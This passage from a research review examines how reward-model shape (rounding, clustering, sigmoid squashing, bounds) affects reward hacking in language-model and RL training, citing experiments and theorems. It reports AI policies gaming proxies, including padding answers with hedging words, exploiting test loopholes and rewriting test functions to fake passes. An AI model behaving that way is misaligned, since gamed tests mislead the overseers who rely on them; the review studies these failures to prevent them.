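1. Score each answer four times with a random 2% of the reward model's units switched off, and compute the standard deviation of the four scores.
2. For each pair of answers, treat the difference between their scores as normally distributed and calculate the probability that it is smaller than a chosen gap Δ.
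3. Merge answers into clusters as long as this probability exceeds a threshold p* for every pair in the cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the ranks as rewards.

For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. If each answer's score has a standard deviation of 2, two answers 4 points apart have a 98% probability of differing by less than 10, so they can share a cluster. For two answers 8 points apart, the probability is 76%, which is below p*, so they cannot. The researchers chose Δ and p* using only 13 handwritten prompts. Using 3, 8 or 12 dropout samples instead of 4 made almost no difference.

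The method was tested on prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark that have several correct answers. Scores for the same prompt counted as tied if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt.

| Reward model | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
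| Skywork V2 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| GRM | 41.4% | 78.5% | 97.0% | 82.6% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% | 56.0% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering did not improve specificity, so the gain comes from grouping the scores into levels. Viswanathan and colleagues call the loss of discriminative ability modest, but it is large on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. Clustering reduced that accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM.

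Clustering limits large gaps between scores as well as removing small ones. An answer gets a lead of one level whether it is 20 or 100 points ahead of the next cluster. The levels also depend on the other answers in the group, so the same answer can earn different rewards in different groups.

### Rewarding hedged language

To test whether rounding prevents exploits, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. Their training data rewarded a main goal, following precise instructions, and a spurious one, using hedging words such as "maybe" and avoiding intensifiers such as "very". In one dataset, 90% of the comparisons paired a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style, and 10% paired a hedged answer with an equally correct confident one. The other dataset had an 80–20 split. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each dataset and used each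 model to train policies, with three runs per method.

Policies trained on the raw score from the 80–20 model first got better at following instructions and then got worse, while using more and more hedging words. One policy answered a riddle with "casino" early in training and later filled its explanation with "possibly". The decline was milder with the 90–10 model. Clustering reduced the hedging and preserved performance on the main task.

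GRPO's magnification of small gaps may explain the rise and fall. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and hedging earns 2. In a group with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, the scores are 12, 10, 2 and 0, and hedging improves an answer's advantage by 0.39. Once the policy answers every question correctly, the scores are 12 and 10, and hedging improves the advantage by 2, about five times as much. Training therefore pushes the policy harder towards the spurious task of hedging as it masters the main task. Clustering removes this push if it puts 12 and 10 on the same level.

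When the researchers clipped the most extreme 20% of scores, training went well with the 90–10 model but failed disastrously with the 80–20 model. They suggest that clipping can sacrifice the main goal when the spurious reward is larger. For example, if clipping raised a wrong answer's score from 0 to 10, it would earn as much as a plain correct one, and only hedging would still affect the reward.

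### Training with real reward models

The final experiment compared raw and clustered scores from the four public reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO under two KL penalties and tested it on instruction following, school mathematics and MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. That gave 24 comparisons, each averaged over three runs. Clustering was significantly better in 10 and significantly worse in none.

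The significance test was lenient, since a difference counted as significant whenever the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages did not overlap. Even so, chance alone should produce only one or two such improvements in 24, so the benefit is probably real. The absence of significant losses is weaker evidence, as the MATH results show. Before training, the model scored 47.2.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw | β = 0.01, clustered | β = 0.05, raw | β = 0.05, clustered |
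|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The drop from 51.6 to 33.4 does not count as significant because one bad run out of three raised the standard deviation to 28.3. The largest gains came with ArmoRM, but both clustered averages for that model are still below the score before training, so clustering only reduced the damage from a poor reward.

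The experiments used one base model and one algorithm, GRPO, which should benefit most from clustering because it magnifies the gaps that clustering removes. The extra scoring made training about 15% slower. Learning may also need more steps, because the policy gets no signal from a group of tied answers. In response to Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance, *Discretizing Reward Models* argues that variance helps the policy learn when the answers differ in quality but misleads it when they are equally good.

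*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, instead recommends continuous partial credit over a right-or-wrong reward. It describes a right-or-wrong reward as two plateaus with a cliff between them, whereas partial credit gives the policy a slope to climb. But it also advises choosing a continuous measure that equals the goal, such as the overlap between a predicted region of an image and the correct one. Small differences in such a measure reflect real differences in performance, so rounding would discard useful information. The case for rounding is strongest when small differences in score are mostly noise.

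In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a conversational model and also found that discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones and delayed reward hacking. But discrete rewards did not prevent every exploit. One judge gave a reward of 1 if a reply sounded human and 0 otherwise, without seeing the earlier conversation. It was over 90% accurate on test replies, yet the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. A judge that saw the conversation was more robust in training, although it was much less accurate on a set of difficult examples.

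### Learning the thresholds from graded preferences

Reward clustering needs a designer to choose the gap that counts as a tie. Human judgements could supply it, because some datasets record whether an answer was slightly, clearly or significantly better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) set out an early framework for such data, with ordinary two-way choices as a special case. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn a set of thresholds along with the reward model. If D is the difference between two answers' scores, the probability that a person's judgement falls between neighbouring thresholds a and b is

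σ(b − D) − σ(a − D).

The middle interval corresponds to answers that are about equally good.

The model with learned thresholds made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same comparisons. The average margin of those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of that fall may be due to scale, since penalising large thresholds in training tends to keep all the scores small. The thresholds also worked better when the model learned them together with the scores. On a held-out test, the jointly trained model predicted the exact strength of preference 29.7% of the time, compared with at most 16.1% when the researchers added thresholds to a finished reward model.

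Ordinal reward models match discretised ones only in their predicted judgements, though Viswanathan and colleagues describe the two as structurally identical. An ordinal model still gives each answer a continuous score, so GRPO could magnify a tiny gap between two equally good answers. To prevent this, a designer would have to treat score differences in the middle interval as ties. Afsharrad and colleagues evaluated their models mainly on benchmarks and did not compare policies trained with those models, so the effect on reward hacking is unknown.

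### Squashing the highest scores

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that Bradley-Terry scores can differ widely between answers of similar quality. Suppose people would prefer answer A to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and answer B to that reference 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice much difference between A and B, but their scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 the KL optimum multiplies the odds of B relative to A by about 10.

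They propose defining a good answer as one that people would prefer to the reference, and making each answer more common in proportion to its probability of being good. For the KL optimum with β = 1 to do this, the reward must be the logarithm of that probability:

log σ(r − r_ref).

This log-sigmoid reward is nearly linear well below the reference score and flattens above it. In the example, it multiplies the odds of B by only 1.01.

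The reference score matters because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, and shifting all the scores for a prompt moves them to a different part of the log-sigmoid curve. Wang and colleagues got worse results when they applied the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score than when they used no transformation. For helpfulness, they used a reference score that about 15% of the starting policy's answers exceed.

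In PPO training, the centred log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw score at every KL divergence tested. It also reduced two known exploits: writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

The log-sigmoid also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have equal sums, but the sum of log-sigmoids is higher for the balanced answer, because the product of its two chances is 1.8 times as large. This can change the ranking of answers, so it also affects best-of-n, where Wang and colleagues found better results too.

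### Bounded rewards

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue for limits in both directions. Their first principle is that the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make it difficult for PPO's second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The second is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

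σ(r − r_ref),

which is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to one from the starting policy.

The policy was Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with PPO for one pass through the data. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
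|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to run from the lowest to the highest score so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. In a separate test, lower fixed ceilings on the score reduced reward hacking.

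The second-best method rescales the scores to a fixed range. At any given moment, this is a linear transformation, so it keeps the reward's shape and has the same effect on the KL optimum as a larger β. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the raw score. Much of the difference between 0.1% and 70.8% may therefore be due to the size of the rewards. The sigmoid's advantage was clearer in a second pass of training, when the win rate fell with the rescaled reward but stayed high with PAR.

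Stronger evidence for the importance of shape comes from a curve that breaks the second principle. It is a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right,

1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 3))),

where x is the centred score. Like PAR, it is bounded between 0 and 1, but at x = 0, where training starts, its slope is nearly 700 times smaller. It then rises abruptly around x = 3 and saturates. Win rates were lower early in training, and reward hacking followed later.

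The reward model's calibration suggests why. Its predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts until they reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a centred score of 1.4, and became unreliable above that. The shifted curve gives almost no reward for improvement below 1.4 and has its steepest slope at 3, where the predicted preference is 95%. It therefore directs most of the training towards scores that mean little. (Its lower half is also convex, which can encourage gambling.)

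PAR helped more with PPO than with GRPO. Under PPO, it prevented a collapse in two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. Under GRPO, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with PAR, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better without PAR. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic, which GRPO does not have. They also note that PAR mainly keeps the policy good for longer and does little to improve the best version reached during training.

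GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also reduce the effect of squashing rewards with a sigmoid. The sigmoid turns centred scores of 5 and 6 into 0.9933 and 0.9975, a gap of only 0.004. But if four answers in a group score 5 and four score 6, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 with or without the sigmoid. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Squashing therefore has no effect in that case.

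Squashing can still help GRPO with outliers. In the earlier example with rewards of 100, 2, 1 and 0, the second-best answer had an advantage of −0.55. If these are centred scores, the sigmoid turns them into 1.00, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The second-best answer's advantage then rises to +0.55, so training reinforces that answer again, although the answer with the inflated score still ranks first.

### Rounding and squashing the same line

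The toy example shows how rounding and squashing affect the same badly wrong reward. The line fitted to the training data was 0.33 + 4x, so the optimiser chooses the maximum length of 10. Suppose a designer either rounds this score to the nearest multiple of 5 or applies a sigmoid centred on the score at x = 2, the longest answer in the data. The table shows the length the optimiser chooses, with true quality in brackets.

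| Penalty per unit of length | Original line | Rounded | Squashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (−40) | Any length from 9.29 to 10 | 10 (−40) |
| 0.001 | 10 (−40) | 9.29 (−30.6) | 4.07 (7.8) |
| 0.1 | 10 (−40) | 9.29 (−30.6) | 2.91 (9.0) |

Rounding barely helps, because the error is much larger than the distance between levels. It also creates an edge at 9.29, where the optimiser stops. Squashing does not help when length isn't penalised, since longer answers still score higher. But it makes the extra reward for very long answers so small that even a tiny length penalty outweighs it.

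The good result also depends on the reference score. If the designer centred the sigmoid on the score at x = 6, far outside the data, an optimiser with a penalty of 0.1 would stop at x = 6.91, where true quality is −6.3.

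## How much is due to shape, and how much to data, features and search

The experiments on transformed scores show that shape can affect training even when a reward model's data, features and mistakes stay the same. The claim that the functional form determines the exploit is much stronger. It needs three premises:

1. The optimiser reaches the proxy's maximum.
2. The location of the maximum follows from the shape.
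3. The training data leave that location open.

A reward model's shape may not determine which exploit an optimiser finds, for any of three reasons. The optimiser may stop before it reaches the maximum, two reward models with the same shape may peak in different places, and the data may determine where the peak is.

### When the data settle the maximum

In the toy example, adding quality measurements at lengths 3 and 4 was enough to correct the piecewise-linear network. With these measurements, the tree's top leaf covers lengths from 2.5 to 3.5, and the least-squares line becomes 2 + 2x. The table shows the length an optimiser chooses under a tiny length penalty, with true quality in brackets.

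| Reward model | Data up to length 2 | Data up to length 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1.5 (6.75) | 2.5 (8.75) |
| Piecewise-linear network | 10 (−40) | 3 (9) |
| Straight line | 10 (−40) | 10 (−40) |

The extra measurements almost correct the tree too, but not the line, which still slopes upwards. If the data were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the line would slope downwards and the optimiser would choose a length of 0. Shape therefore matters most beyond the range of the data, or where the chosen form is too rigid to fit the data.

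Preference data for real tasks usually have gaps. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the state can make a learned reward less faithful. Optimising such a reward drove the policy away from the training data, towards behaviour with a high learned reward and a low true one. The third premise is therefore often true, but something other than shape may determine the learned reward where the data have gaps.

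### Different shapes, the same exploit

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, compared a stepped reward with a smooth one from the same trained model. At each split, their tree sends an input x left with probability σ(β(w·x + b)), where w and b are learned and β controls how abruptly the probability changes. The soft output is the average of all leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, so it varies smoothly with x. The hard output is the reward of the most probable leaf, so it is piecewise-constant.

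Their first test was CartPole, a control task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The true reward is 1 for each timestep that the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, up to a total of 200. Kalra and Brown used this reward to label 2,000 pairs of random runs. The pole usually fell long before the cart reached the limit, so the data contained little evidence that position mattered. They trained a four-leaf tree and a small neural network on these comparisons, then used PPO to train policies on each learned reward. The table gives the average true reward over ten training runs.

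| Starting position | Tree, hard output | Tree, soft output | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 200.0 | 190.9 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| Near the edge | 7.7 | 8.8 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

All three learned rewards failed near the edge. The neural network appeared to do better there because of a few good results, but the mean of the middle half of its results was only 8.8, against 7.9 for the hard tree and 8.3 for the soft one. Every reward model received the cart's position as an input, but the data contained almost nothing from which a model could learn to use it. A reward that ignores position is flat along that dimension, whether it responds to the pole's angle with a step or a curve.

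On Beam Rider, an Atari game about shooting enemy ships, agents trained with either the tree or the neural network as the reward model moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. The tree probably caused this in its agents by giving a reward of 1 to frames in which a shot was about to hit an enemy and 0 to frames in which it had hit. The screen flashes yellow both after a hit and when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to associate the flash with low reward. Kalra and Brown could not inspect the neural network in the same way, and its agents may have behaved this way for a different reason.

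Hard and soft outputs did lead to different performance. In the grid tasks below, each square shows a handwritten digit and the agent earns that digit's value. Grid results are percentages of the best possible return, and game results are average scores. A "balanced" tree was trained with an extra penalty that encouraged it to use both branches of each split equally.

| Task | Tree, hard output | Tree, soft output | Neural network |
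|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, digits 0–3 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Grid, digits 0–9 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 50.0 | 20.2 | 58.3 |
| Breakout, balanced tree | 51.5 | 83.5 | 58.3 |
| Beam Rider | 189.4 | 237.2 | 323.1 |
| Beam Rider, balanced tree | 107.6 | 39.9 | 323.1 |

The soft output was slightly better on both grids. In the games, balancing the tree changed which output did better. The standard deviation exceeded the mean in every game result with a tree, so the differences between outputs there may be due to chance. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards were too sparse for the more difficult tasks. On the grids, the design of the leaves mattered more than the choice of output. When each leaf's reward had to come from a fixed list, performance with either output fell to 71.7% on the smaller grid and 79.6% on the larger one.

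The tree's practical advantage was that its error was visible before anyone trained a policy. Maps of the CartPole tree's splits showed that it relied mostly on the pole's angle, whereas the neural network's fault became visible only after reinforcement learning. This advantage shrinks as trees get deeper. It also shrinks with the soft output, because each reward then depends on every leaf.

These results count against the premise that a reward model's shape determines where its maximum lies. So do Bewley and colleagues' aircraft experiments, in which tree and neural network reward models led to similar flying on two of the three tasks.

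### The same shape, different maxima

Reward models with the same general form can also give their highest scores to different answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The model built on the language model Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

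Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and they traced it to the word probabilities of the original pretrained models. They identified the single words that scored highest but did not test whether a policy would learn to produce them. Still, the results are clear evidence that pretraining can determine what a reward model favours where the preference data do not.

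### Whether the optimiser gets there

The maximum matters only if the optimiser can get close to it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of how this depends on the policy's capability. They designed nine flawed proxies for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the policy's network by two to four orders of magnitude and, in some tests, also its training time, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations. For five of the nine proxies, greater capability lowered the true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

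One sudden drop occurred in a traffic task. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto a highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway from having to slow down. Suppose merging leaves 20 cars travelling at 27 metres per second. If stopping one car lets the other 19 travel at 30, the average speed rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never arrives.

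Shape is part of the explanation here. Average speed is linear in each car's speed, while journey time is distance divided by speed, so it grows without limit as a car slows to a halt. But shape can't be the full explanation, because the proxy had the same shape for the small networks and they did not use the exploit.

Newer studies of language models have found that greater capability can increase or reduce hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against a test suite with three known loopholes. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of those tests but less than 10% of a complete set. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for the one with 7 billion and 65% for the one with 14 billion.

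In *SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, although no gap closed completely. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that under one reward design, the hack rate fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion. Under a weaker reward design, the rate at 32 billion was 18.3%, so both reward design and model size mattered.

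A simple calculation can reconcile these results. Under a pass/fail reward, suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p and a cheating attempt with probability q. Cheating has higher expected reward exactly when q is greater than p, so the better strategy can change with the model or the task while the reward function stays the same. A more capable model may be better at both kinds of attempt, so q − p may rise or fall. Harder tasks reduce p and may leave q unchanged. This fits the

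 finding in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) that hacking increased with task difficulty for most models.

The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that comparisons between models do not isolate capability, because the models also differ in training and architecture. *Countdown-Code* found large differences between model families even under identical training. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a closer comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained with further reinforcement learning. The exploit rate on a tool-use benchmark was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero.

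The timing of an exploit depends on the policy's history and training settings as well as the reward function. When Beigi and colleagues switched a policy that was already hacking to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the original tests, and the rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. *SimHack* (2026) uses training settings, such as model size, learning rate and the number of answers sampled, to predict when at least half of a policy's sampled answers will be hacks. Its median error was 11.3% of the actual onset time.

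### No shape is safe for every policy

A designer might still hope to find a shape that is safe regardless of the data and the search method. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues rules this out if a safe proxy has to be unhackable, so that it and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders (ties are allowed). Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same expected return or if both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, a constant reward, but the theorem allows both.)

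The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in visit frequencies. Let p and r be arrows of length 1 that point in the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest among achievable frequencies, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction p − r changes the two rewards in proportion to

proxy: p·(p − r) = 1 − cos θ

true reward: r·(p − r) = −(1 − cos θ).

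Unless θ is zero, there is a direction of change in the policy that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A policy that takes every action with positive probability can be changed slightly in any achievable direction, so there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. The argument is the same whether the proxy is a step function, a straight line or a neural network.

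Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, while the proxy reward is 1 for each room. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, the proxy never reverses the true order of policies. Random choices make a reversal possible. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten gives an average proxy reward of 1.1 and a true reward of 1.15. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

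Even a proxy that ranks every outcome correctly can be hackable. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that gets the best outcome one time in five and the worst otherwise averages a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.4. A policy that always gets the middle outcome earns 1 on both, so the worse policy has the higher proxy reward. Yet a correct ranking guarantees that the KL optimum is no worse than the starting policy. A hackable proxy can therefore be safe under a particular training method, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking.

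Restricting the set of policies helps in some cases. The theorem still applies if the designer considers only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small steps in every direction. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear function can only rise, fall or stay constant, so it cannot make two policies tie without making them all tie.

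The proof for finite sets works by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie. A designer would need to know the true reward to follow this procedure, so the result is of little practical help in choosing a shape.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser definition of hacking. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and they count hacking only if optimisation leaves the true reward below that policy's level. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let c be their correlation. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, the base policy's average of (new visit frequency / old visit frequency − 1)². Then

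true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)) / c.

The square-root term is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can contribute to the proxy gain. With c = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, it equals 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. The bound depends on the correlation and on how far the policy moves, and it holds for a reward model of any shape. In four test settings, including language-model training, penalising the χ² divergence reduced hacking more than the usual penalty on action probabilities did.

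### Exploits outside the reward function

An agent that can tamper with the scoring program does not need to exploit the reward's shape. It can make the program report a false pass as easily as a false score from a neural network. Wang and colleagues classify tampering with tests, logs and sensors separately from exploits of flaws in the score.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models rewrite the function that tested their code, but did not prompt them to do so. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test, the same as in a comparison run without this permission. In all five runs of each model, the model first tried to tamper with the test function and mostly failed, then turned to honest solutions, and later returned to tampering with a more effective method.

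Honest solutions received the same reward as tampering, so the outcome depended on how often the models could succeed honestly. On easier problems, the stronger model kept solving them honestly, while the weaker one still returned to tampering. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update, tampering returned sooner. In these tests, they changed how much reward was available from honest solutions and kept the pass/fail rule.

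Access also determines which exploit a policy uses. Beigi and colleagues took a policy that was already hacking and closed two of the three loopholes in its tests. In each version of the experiment, 85–91% of the remaining hacks used the loophole left open, although the reward was still the share of tests passed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues more generally that patching a reward can make a policy jump to a more sophisticated exploit.

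In principle, a reward function could penalise tampering if its input included the state of the scoring program. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider the line between tampering and other reward hacking imprecise. But a function that scores only the submitted answer cannot distinguish the two, whatever its shape.

A planner with a perfect reward can still go wrong if its model of the environment is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bounds the resulting mistakes for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound depends on δ, the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities measured by total variation distance, and H, the effective number of steps the planner looks ahead. The model cannot reverse the order of two policies if the gap between them is larger than H²δ both in the model and in reality. With δ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.1 for a horizon of 10 and 10 for a horizon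 of 100. A longer horizon can therefore lead to serious mistakes that the reward model did not cause.

### A weaker claim and how to test it

The evidence better supports a more limited role for shape. The data, features, environment and search method largely determine which behaviours a policy can reach and which features affect its reward. Among those behaviours, shape influences how far the policy pushes a feature. On CartPole, neither a stepped nor a curved reward gave the policy an incentive to control position when the reward didn't depend on it. But when Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum, the same scoring model led to a different exploit, much later in training.

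The most direct test is to move a threshold and change nothing else. If a policy stops just above 50 when the threshold is 50 and just above 60 when it is 60, the threshold explains where it stops. Replacing the step with a gradual slope should then spread out the stopping points. If the policy still edits the tests or hides at the side of the screen with the slope in place, the step was not responsible for that exploit.

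A broader experiment would cross several shapes with several datasets, search methods and policy sizes. It should record which feature each policy exploits separately from how far the policy pushes it. If the weaker claim is right, the dataset will mostly explain which feature is exploited, and the shape will have more influence on how far it is pushed. Researchers could start with CartPole, which takes little compute, using one dataset of ordinary random runs and another that includes many starts near the edge of the track. To stop the reward models from learning different mistakes, they could train one neural network and fit a tree to its scores, as Kalra and Brown suggest for existing reward models. The researchers would also need to check that the tree had preserved the network's preferences.

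Such experiments need enough runs to separate the effect of shape from chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 300 points, about the spread on Beam Rider, then an 80% chance of detecting a 50-point difference at the 5% significance level takes about 565 runs per shape, compared with the ten that Kalra and Brown used.
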